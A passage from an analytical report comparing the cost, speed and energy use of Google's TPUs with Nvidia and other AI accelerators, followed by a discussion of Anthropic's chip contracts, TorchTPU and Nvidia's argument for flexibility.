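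According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia responded quickly, putting engineers and AI agents to work on nights and weekends in the United States and China to improve its Qwen3.5 result. They say its first new entry, on a GB300 in FP4, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood in FP8 across most of the range, though they report parity elsewhere in the same article. They expect Nvidia to regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work, but not in FP8 on some models.

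By mid-November, SemiAnalysis's page listed the B200 at $0.007 per million tokens for agents on Qwen3.5, down 44% from mid-September, and the B300 at the same cost, down 72%. Rankings that can change this much in two months are a poor basis for choosing hardware a company will keep for five years. Hourly cost is steadier, and Ironwood has kept its advantage on that measure.

### Older TPUs at rental prices

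TPUs had done much worse in earlier tests. Artificial Analysis ran Llama 3.3 70B on rented chips at 30 tokens per second per user. Diakov, writing for the news site AIGazine, reports that a million tokens, prompts included, cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood. Artificial Analysis no longer shows the TPU result on its hardware pages, so these figures are second-hand.

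Rental prices can't explain a gap of this size. Diakov gives the v6e's price as $2.70 an hour, so at $5.13 per million tokens, each chip must have processed only about 146 tokens per second. To match the H100's cost per token at that speed, Google would have had to rent out the v6e for about $0.56 an hour.

Several things probably held the v6e back. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight, Llama's weights alone fill more than two chips. A single Ironwood has about six times as much memory and can easily hold them. Llama's attention heads also fill only half the width of the v6e's arrays, as they do on Ironwood. The software was immature too. Diakov notes that Llama was the only model in the test that vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, could run on the v6e.

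Trelis' *TPU vs GPU*, a small independent test, found a similar gap. It ran the 27-billion-weight Gemma model in 16-bit numbers on eight v6e chips, one H200 and two H100s, with prompts of 5,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. With eight requests at once, a million tokens cost $2.85 on the TPUs, $0.57 on the H200 and $0.74 on the H100s. The TPUs produced the first token slightly sooner, at 0.79 seconds against 0.9. But the customer was paying for a lot of idle hardware, because the eight TPUs served only eight users and the model needs only about 54 of their 256 gigabytes. A test with two to four TPUs, or with hundreds of users, would have been a fairer comparison.

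### CCL-Bench

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out price and records how each chip's time is used. It collects detailed logs of every run at Cornell University so that other researchers can find out why one system beat another. It compares the v6e with Nvidia's A100, which is four years older and has about a third of the v6e's peak 16-bit rate. Each figure below is an average over all the runs submitted for that job.

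| Job | A100 time per step | TPU v6e time per step | Time spent communicating, A100 / v6e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, inference | 46 ms | 23 ms | 38% / 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inference | 43 ms | 21 ms | 36% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B, inference | 0.12 s | 1.09 s | 36% / 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training | 3.0 times the TPU's | – | 35% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B, training | 39.9 times the TPU's | – | 93% / 2% |

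The twofold lead on the two dense models is smaller than the difference in peak rates would suggest. The 40-fold lead in the last row comes mainly from the difference in networks. The A100s sat in servers of four, with links of 300 gigabytes per second inside each server but only 25 between servers, and they spent nearly all their time exchanging data. The TPUs have links of 100 gigabytes per second throughout a 256-chip pod.

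On the small mixture-of-experts model, the TPU was nine times slower. Communication took only 1% of its time, so the delay must have arisen on the chips themselves. One possible cause is poor software for sorting tokens among the experts, which Google's engineers had to rewrite for Ironwood.

Ding and colleagues also report that the v6e used its arithmetic units more fully than the A100 on all five jobs, for example 41% against 28% on Llama inference. This comparison is unreliable because their software divides the work by the length of the whole step for GPUs, but for TPUs it divides only by the time the chip spent doing arithmetic, which leaves out waiting and communication. This may be why the TPU scored higher even on the job where it was nine times slower.

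Their step times are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives 21 milliseconds per step, but in a separate experiment with the same Llama model, batch size and prompt length, the v6e took 222 milliseconds without splitting the model, 85 when they split it four ways and 98 when they split it eight ways.

CCL-Bench is more convincing on software. Running the same model on the same A100s, vLLM used 28% of the chips' peak rate and its rival SGLang used 16%, but SGLang was faster on the mixture-of-experts model. In training, one program at the best settings Ding and colleagues found ran up to three times slower than another at its best settings on identical hardware. A change of software could easily produce a gap of 20% or even 50% between two chips.

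### Who enters MLPerf

Companies tune their own systems for the MLPerf benchmarks, and a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part. The Decoder reports that neither Google's Ironwood nor Cerebras appeared in version 6.0 of the inference benchmark in spring 2026, and that only Nvidia submitted results for all the new models and scenarios. Software improvements alone had doubled Nvidia's throughput on some unchanged hardware.

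*MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the September round included an AMD entry with 512 MI355X GPUs and the first results for Vera Rubin. Google did enter the training benchmark. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) describes Google as keeping pace in the November round with Nvidia, which used up to 10,240 GPUs.

MLPerf results don't include prices, so they don't show which chip is cheaper. MLPerf Endpoints, the new benchmark that produced the Vera Rubin figures above, fixes an older weakness by publishing results at many loads instead of one. Nexithon Technologies argues that buyers should also compare goodput per dollar, where goodput is the output that meets a service's limits on delay.

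### The fastest answers

Cerebras and Groq compete on speed for a single user. Artificial Analysis reported 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras and about 3,400 on Nvidia's Groq-based rack. Both figures are far above any Ironwood or Blackwell result in the InferenceX tests, though InferenceX used much larger models.

Nobody has published an independent cost per token for these chips that is comparable to the InferenceX figures. By the earlier estimate, one of the rack's language processing units produces about a sixth as many tokens per second as an Ironwood, so it would have to cost less than about $0.20 an hour to match Ironwood's cost per token. The rack's customers are paying for speed, and GPU software is starting to compete for some of them. SemiAnalysis reports that Xiaomi and the Chinese model developer Z.ai already use TileRT, a program for very fast decode on ordinary GPUs, in production.

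### Energy per token

Independent measurements of energy use are scarcer than measurements of cost, and none seems to cover TPUs. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) comes closest to a standard method. The benchmark replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, measures how many agents a system can serve at once within limits on speed and delay, and divides that number by the power the accelerators actually draw. Nvidia's Blackwell systems led the first round in June, well ahead of the older Hopper generation, and full racks did better per megawatt than single servers.

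The test included only Nvidia and AMD chips. Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD's MI355X, so the latter two may have more room to improve. The power figure covers the GPU and its memory but excludes host processors, networking and cooling. This favours racks, which use more power for networking than single servers do.

Only estimates are available for Ironwood's energy use. If it draws about a kilowatt, as XPU.pub estimates, it uses about 0.11 joules per token at 9,364 tokens per second, counting prompt tokens. At Nvidia's rating of 1,000 watts, the B200 would use about the same amount per token. These figures don't show a large energy advantage for either chip, although real power draw could differ from them considerably.

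Electricity is also a small part of the cost. With cooling and a share of the server, a one-kilowatt chip might use 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 9% of Ironwood's $1.21. Energy per token matters more to a company that can't get more power for its data centre, because a chip that does twice as much work per watt doubles the number of tokens it can sell.

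### Chips with only their makers' figures

Google claims 80% better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i, but outsiders can't test this until they can rent the chip. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives late 2027 as the target date for both the 8i and the 8t. Ibarra and colleagues forecast that the 8i will compete with Nvidia's Rubin rack because it has FP4 circuits.

Nvidia claims an even larger gain for Rubin, with more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agentic work (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). The figure rests on MLPerf Endpoints results, so the tests followed common rules, but Nvidia ran them and chose the comparison. The ratio depends heavily on the speed per user at which Nvidia compares the two systems, because the older system's output falls steeply as it nears its top speed.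 Other companies will also want to know the cost per hour, which MLPerf doesn't cover.

SemiAnalysis has since added both Rubin and Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip, to InferenceX. The Chinese trade press covered Jalapeño's results in August, and Leiphone asked in *Jalapeño 跑分炸场，GPU 推理路线开始分裂？* whether the industry's approach to inference on GPUs was starting to split. Amazon's Trainium3, which SemiAnalysis had promised to add in 2026, was still missing in November. Only Etched and its customers have reported results for its chips.

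Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index for comparing chips without waiting for such tests. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and expresses each chip's capacity as a number of GB300s. It is a better guide than peak operations per second, but it can't capture differences in software, which the other tests show to be large.

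The table gathers the main results by who produced them.

| System | Test | Result | Tester | Cost basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Qwen3.5 397B, FP8, 20 tokens/s per user | 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 | Ibarra and colleagues, with Google's software | Modelled ownership |
| Ironwood | Qwen3.5 397B, FP8, 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 per million tokens; B200 $0.222 | Ibarra and colleagues, with Google's software | Modelled ownership |
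| Ironwood | GLM-5.2 agents, FP8 | 1.2–2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200, B300 and MI355X | Shan and colleagues | Modelled ownership |
| TPU v6e | Llama 3.3 70B, 30 tokens/s per user | $5.13 per million tokens; H100 $1.06 | Artificial Analysis, as reported by Diakov | Rental price |
| TPU v6e | Gemma 27B, 8 requests at once | $2.85 per million tokens; H200 $0.57 | Trelis | Rental price |
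| TPU v6e | DeepSeek-MoE 16B, inference | 1.09 s per step; A100 0.12 s | Ding and colleagues | None |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,936 tokens/s per user | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 31B | About 3,400 tokens/s per user | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | MLPerf Endpoints, 5 requests at once | 161 tokens/s per user | Nvidia, under MLPerf rules | None |
| TPU 8i | Google's own comparison | 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood | Google | Google's own |
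| Trainium3 | – | No independent result by early December 2026 | – | – |

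## 2025 and 2026: who uses custom chips, and what switching takes

A lower cost per token helps a company only if it can get the chips and move its programs to them. Google has done both for longer than anyone else. It trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Other companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud.

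### From renting TPUs to selling them

That began to change in late 2025. The Information's *Google Battles Nvidia with TPUs and OpenAI With Pretraining, Automating Wall Street* (2025) reports that Google was offering TPUs to Meta and to financial firms for their own data centres. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed the plan in April 2026 on the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and said a "select group of customers" would get the hardware first. He named three existing TPU users: the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Alphabet expected most of the revenue from hardware sales to arrive in 2027.

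Google Cloud first counted TPU sales in its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In September its head, Thomas Kurian, said Google earns money from TPUs by renting them out in its own cloud, selling whole systems for customers' data centres, and selling through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone (IEEE ComSoc, *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). The venture appears to be Crux AI, in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet's quarterly filing includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, about 3% of the company's backlog of signed but unfulfilled orders (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Oracle, which has no AI accelerator of its own, has also agreed to offer TPU systems.

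Kurian said in October that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers and that system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). He gave no dollar figure and said the ordinary cloud business had brought in the vast majority of the quarter's $30.7 billion. Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast TPU system sales of 0.3 gigawatts for the last six months of 2026, rising to 3.2 gigawatts, worth $84 billion, in 2027. The system sales business has barely started, and the 2027 forecast would be about two-thirds of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its current rate.

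### Anthropic's contracts

The largest disclosed outside user is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. These figures are consistent with each other, since a million Ironwoods at roughly a kilowatt each need a gigawatt before cooling and servers. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for several more gigawatts, starting in 2027. Google Cloud (2026) said some of this would come through its cloud and some as TPUs supplied by Broadcom. Broadcom put its part at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

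Anthropic gave firmer details in October 2026 in the prospectus for its share offering. The table follows *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), except for the Google minimum. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised that minimum from $114.5 billion in an amended version of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
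|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI (Nvidia GPUs) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | From early 2027, on 90 days' notice |
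| Google and others (more TPUs) | $125–150 billion, an estimate | Delivery 2028–2031 | – |

Google, Amazon and the later TPU capacity make up nearly 70% of these sums. The share for custom chips is probably smaller, because both clouds also rent out Nvidia GPUs and sell other services. Even so, a leading AI developer plans to spend heavily on chips that Nvidia didn't design.

For TPUs that come from outside Google's cloud, Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom, which also lends it the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion, so borrowing on these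 terms could use up much of the saving from a cheaper chip. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also describes a reported $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, but Augment found no confirmation that the deal had closed.

Google and Amazon supply Anthropic's chips and also invest in the company. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and will invest up to $15 billion more as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. The chip contracts are therefore weaker evidence of the chips' quality than ordinary purchases would be. Kurian, whose company sells the chips, attributed Anthropic's choice to the price-performance its teams had seen over several years.

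### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic said in April that Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner. The investment company inter.capital says their agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3, more than the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Broadcom. Kurian says Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's, but he didn't say how he measured it.

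Microsoft is less far along. It runs OpenAI models on its Maia chips and wants outside customers for them, and Anthropic is reportedly in talks to rent some. Meta has four new MTIA chips, which it builds for its own services, with Broadcom as design partner until at least 2029. It is also installing a gigawatt of AMD's GPUs.

### How much AI computing runs on custom chips

Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated its share at over 60%, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest. These figures are rough because most chip makers don't publish unit sales. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue, as its *Methodology* explains.

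GPUs have a larger share of revenue, roughly 80% by the estimate that Patel and Singh cite. Part of the gap comes from Nvidia's margin, which Google doesn't pay on its own TPUs. If GPU buyers pay twice as much per unit of computing, an 80% share of spending is only a 67% share of capacity. Epoch AI has so far based its TPU cost figures on what Google pays its suppliers, but plans to adjust them now that outsiders buy TPUs too. Some of the apparent growth in TPU spending will then come from that adjustment.

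Anthropic's first order gives an idea of how quickly capacity could shift. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute in May was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. One Ironwood has 2.3 times the H100's peak speed at the same precision, so a million would equal 2.3 million H100s, or about 12% of that total. The TPU share will rise by less than this because Nvidia's sales are also growing.

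### Why buyers switch

Price is the simplest reason to choose TPUs. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a gross margin of 30% on TPU systems, while Nvidia's was 75% in its 2025 financial year. At those margins, a product that costs $1 to make would sell for $1.43 from Google and $4 from Nvidia. The real difference is smaller, because Broadcom takes a profit before Google does and much of a server's cost is the same whichever chip it holds. Google can still undercut Nvidia and make money, as the cost of Ironwood's tokens shows.

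Scarcity also pushes buyers towards custom chips. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "the market for compute is intensely competitive", and it uses TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. But custom chips depend on many of the same factories as Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Microsoft's Maia 200, which needs HBM. Chips with HBM also need advanced packaging, which mounts the memory stacks and the processor on a shared base. A customer that moves to TPUs therefore waits for Google's supply of memory and packaging instead of Nvidia's, and that wait is also long. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still short of capacity for its own models, so each TPU it sells is one it can't use itself.

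Limited power may not be a strong reason to switch chips. Buyers now sign contracts in gigawatts, and Morgan Stanley's forecast implies about $26 billion of TPU hardware per gigawatt. A company with a fixed power supply wants as many tokens per watt as possible, but Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 seem to use similar amounts of energy per token. Finding a site with a working power connection may matter more than the choice of chip. Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

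A buyer with a real alternative can also bargain, as OpenAI's estimated 30% saving on its Nvidia fleet suggests. Anthropic has gone further and built a software layer that spreads its work over all four kinds of chip, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Forlini (2026) says in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the layer took years of investment. Moving from Nvidia to Google, though, makes a buyer dependent on a company that sells its own models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn from its usage.

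Few companies need to design a chip to get these benefits. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and at that scale a good custom chip would easily recover its design cost. But the chip would take years to arrive, and the design might fail. Anthropic avoids both problems by renting or leasing TPUs. Google also benefits, because each outside sale spreads its design costs over more chips.

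### TorchTPU

A lower price is little help to a company whose code runs only on Nvidia's chips. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, had discouraged switching long before 2024. Most developers now use it through PyTorch, a Python library that The Stack says underpins most AI research and production. The Stack also quotes Lee Howes, who leads engineering on Google's new PyTorch software, as acknowledging that access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

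Moving PyTorch code to TPUs is difficult because the two work differently. PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, in which the chip carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop anywhere and look at the numbers. Eager mode suits GPUs, which have a ready-made function for each common operation. TPUs depend on the XLA compiler, which works best when it can plan a long series of operations in advance.

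Google had tried to bridge this gap before. PyTorch/XLA, a Python package, passes PyTorch programs to the compiler. Later, vLLM, the program for serving models, used a single path to run both PyTorch models and models written in JAX, Google's library for numerical programs, on TPUs. A tool called TorchAX translated the PyTorch code into JAX operations, so developers could run a PyTorch model without rewriting it. But much of the software around the model had to be rebuilt for JAX, including the code that schedules requests and groups them into batches.

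TorchTPU removes that detour by making the TPU a device inside PyTorch. In the example in *TorchTPU* (2026), a set of Google conference slides, a programmer only replaces "cuda" with "tpu" in the lines that send the model and its data to the chip. Google's engineering post, also titled *TorchTPU*, describes three eager modes. Debug Eager helps programmers find errors. Strict Eager follows PyTorch's usual behaviour, sending operations one after another without waiting for each to finish. Fused Eager combines operations as they arrive, for example a matrix product and the addition and activation function that follow it. The chip then starts one program instead of three, and can keep the intermediate results in its fast on-chip memory. Google says Fused Eager makes programs 50% to over 100% faster.

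For top speed, the programmer calls PyTorch's compile command, and TorchTPU passes the whole calculation to XLA. PyTorch/XLA expected every chip in a job to run the same program, but TorchTPU also supports the many PyTorch scripts in which one process does something extra, such as writing a log.

Moving a model to TPUs still takes some work. The compiler builds a program for particular input sizes, so a new prompt length can trigger a fresh compilation. Developers usually avoid this by padding prompts to a few fixed lengths, which wastes arithmetic. If the lengths are powers of two, the chip processes a 1,100-token prompt as 2,048 tokens, and 46% of the positions are padding. Google plans to reduce recompilation in TorchTPU and to support changing sizes directly. TorchTPU can't change the width of Ironwood's arrays, so models with narrow attention heads will still waste part of them.

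The fastest code for attention and other demanding steps still consists of kernels, small programs that engineers write by hand for one type of chip. For TPUs, they write them in Pallas, a language that works with JAX. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, TorchTPU can call existing Pallas kernels. But CUDA kernels won't run on a TPU, so a company that relies on its own must write new ones. The "one word" change therefore applies to ordinary PyTorch code. Google spent hundreds of engineering hours on Qwen3.5, mostly on the parts that need special treatment. SemiAnalysis expects TorchTPU to bring TPUs closer to supporting new models on the day of release, as Nvidia's chips do.

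In early September 2026 TorchTPU was still in private beta, and SemiAnalysis expected Google to publish the code around mid-October, at the PyTorch Conference. It is unclear whether Google met that date.

### Nvidia's case for flexibility

Nvidia argues that buyers who compare only today's prices undervalue a chip that can run any AI model. In November 2025, after the reports about Google and Meta, the company described itself on social media as "the only platform that runs every AI model". A few days earlier, its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said on an earnings call (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*) that A100 GPUs, which Nvidia launched in 2020, were still fully used because CUDA keeps old chips compatible with new software. She said most accelerators without CUDA become obsolete within a few years as models change.

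The size of this advantage depends on what a used chip is worth. If a B200 cost 43% more to buy than an Ironwood, the same as the gap in their hourly costs, and the chips were equally fast, the B200's owner would have to resell it for about 30% of its purchase price to match the cost of an Ironwood with no resale value. That seems possible if AI computing is still scarce at that point, because thousands of companies already have CUDA code and could use the GPU, while a used TPU has far fewer potential buyers.

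Lenders seem to see the risk. In the reported $36 billion deal for Anthropic's TPUs, Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' remaining value to lenders holding the safest class of debt. Anthropic can also leave its Nvidia contracts with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, whereas it owes Google a minimum payment for years even if it doesn't use the capacity. This may be because SpaceXAI could easily find another tenant for its GPUs. But SpaceXAI can cancel too, and it may simply want the option to take the chips back for its own models.

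TPU users have good evidence against the claim about obsolescence. TPUs designed before the transformer paper came out later ran transformers, and Ironwood now runs Kimi K3 and other models that developers built for GPUs. Google also has enough work of its own to keep old chips in use without selling them.

A large AI developer only needs chips that run its own models, and it can get flexibility from having several kinds. Anthropic says its mix of platforms gives its customers better performance and more resilience, and its software can move work to whichever chip suits the task. Most companies don't have the resources to spend years developing such software. Nvidia's argument is stronger for them, because a GPU gives them the same flexibility without that work.
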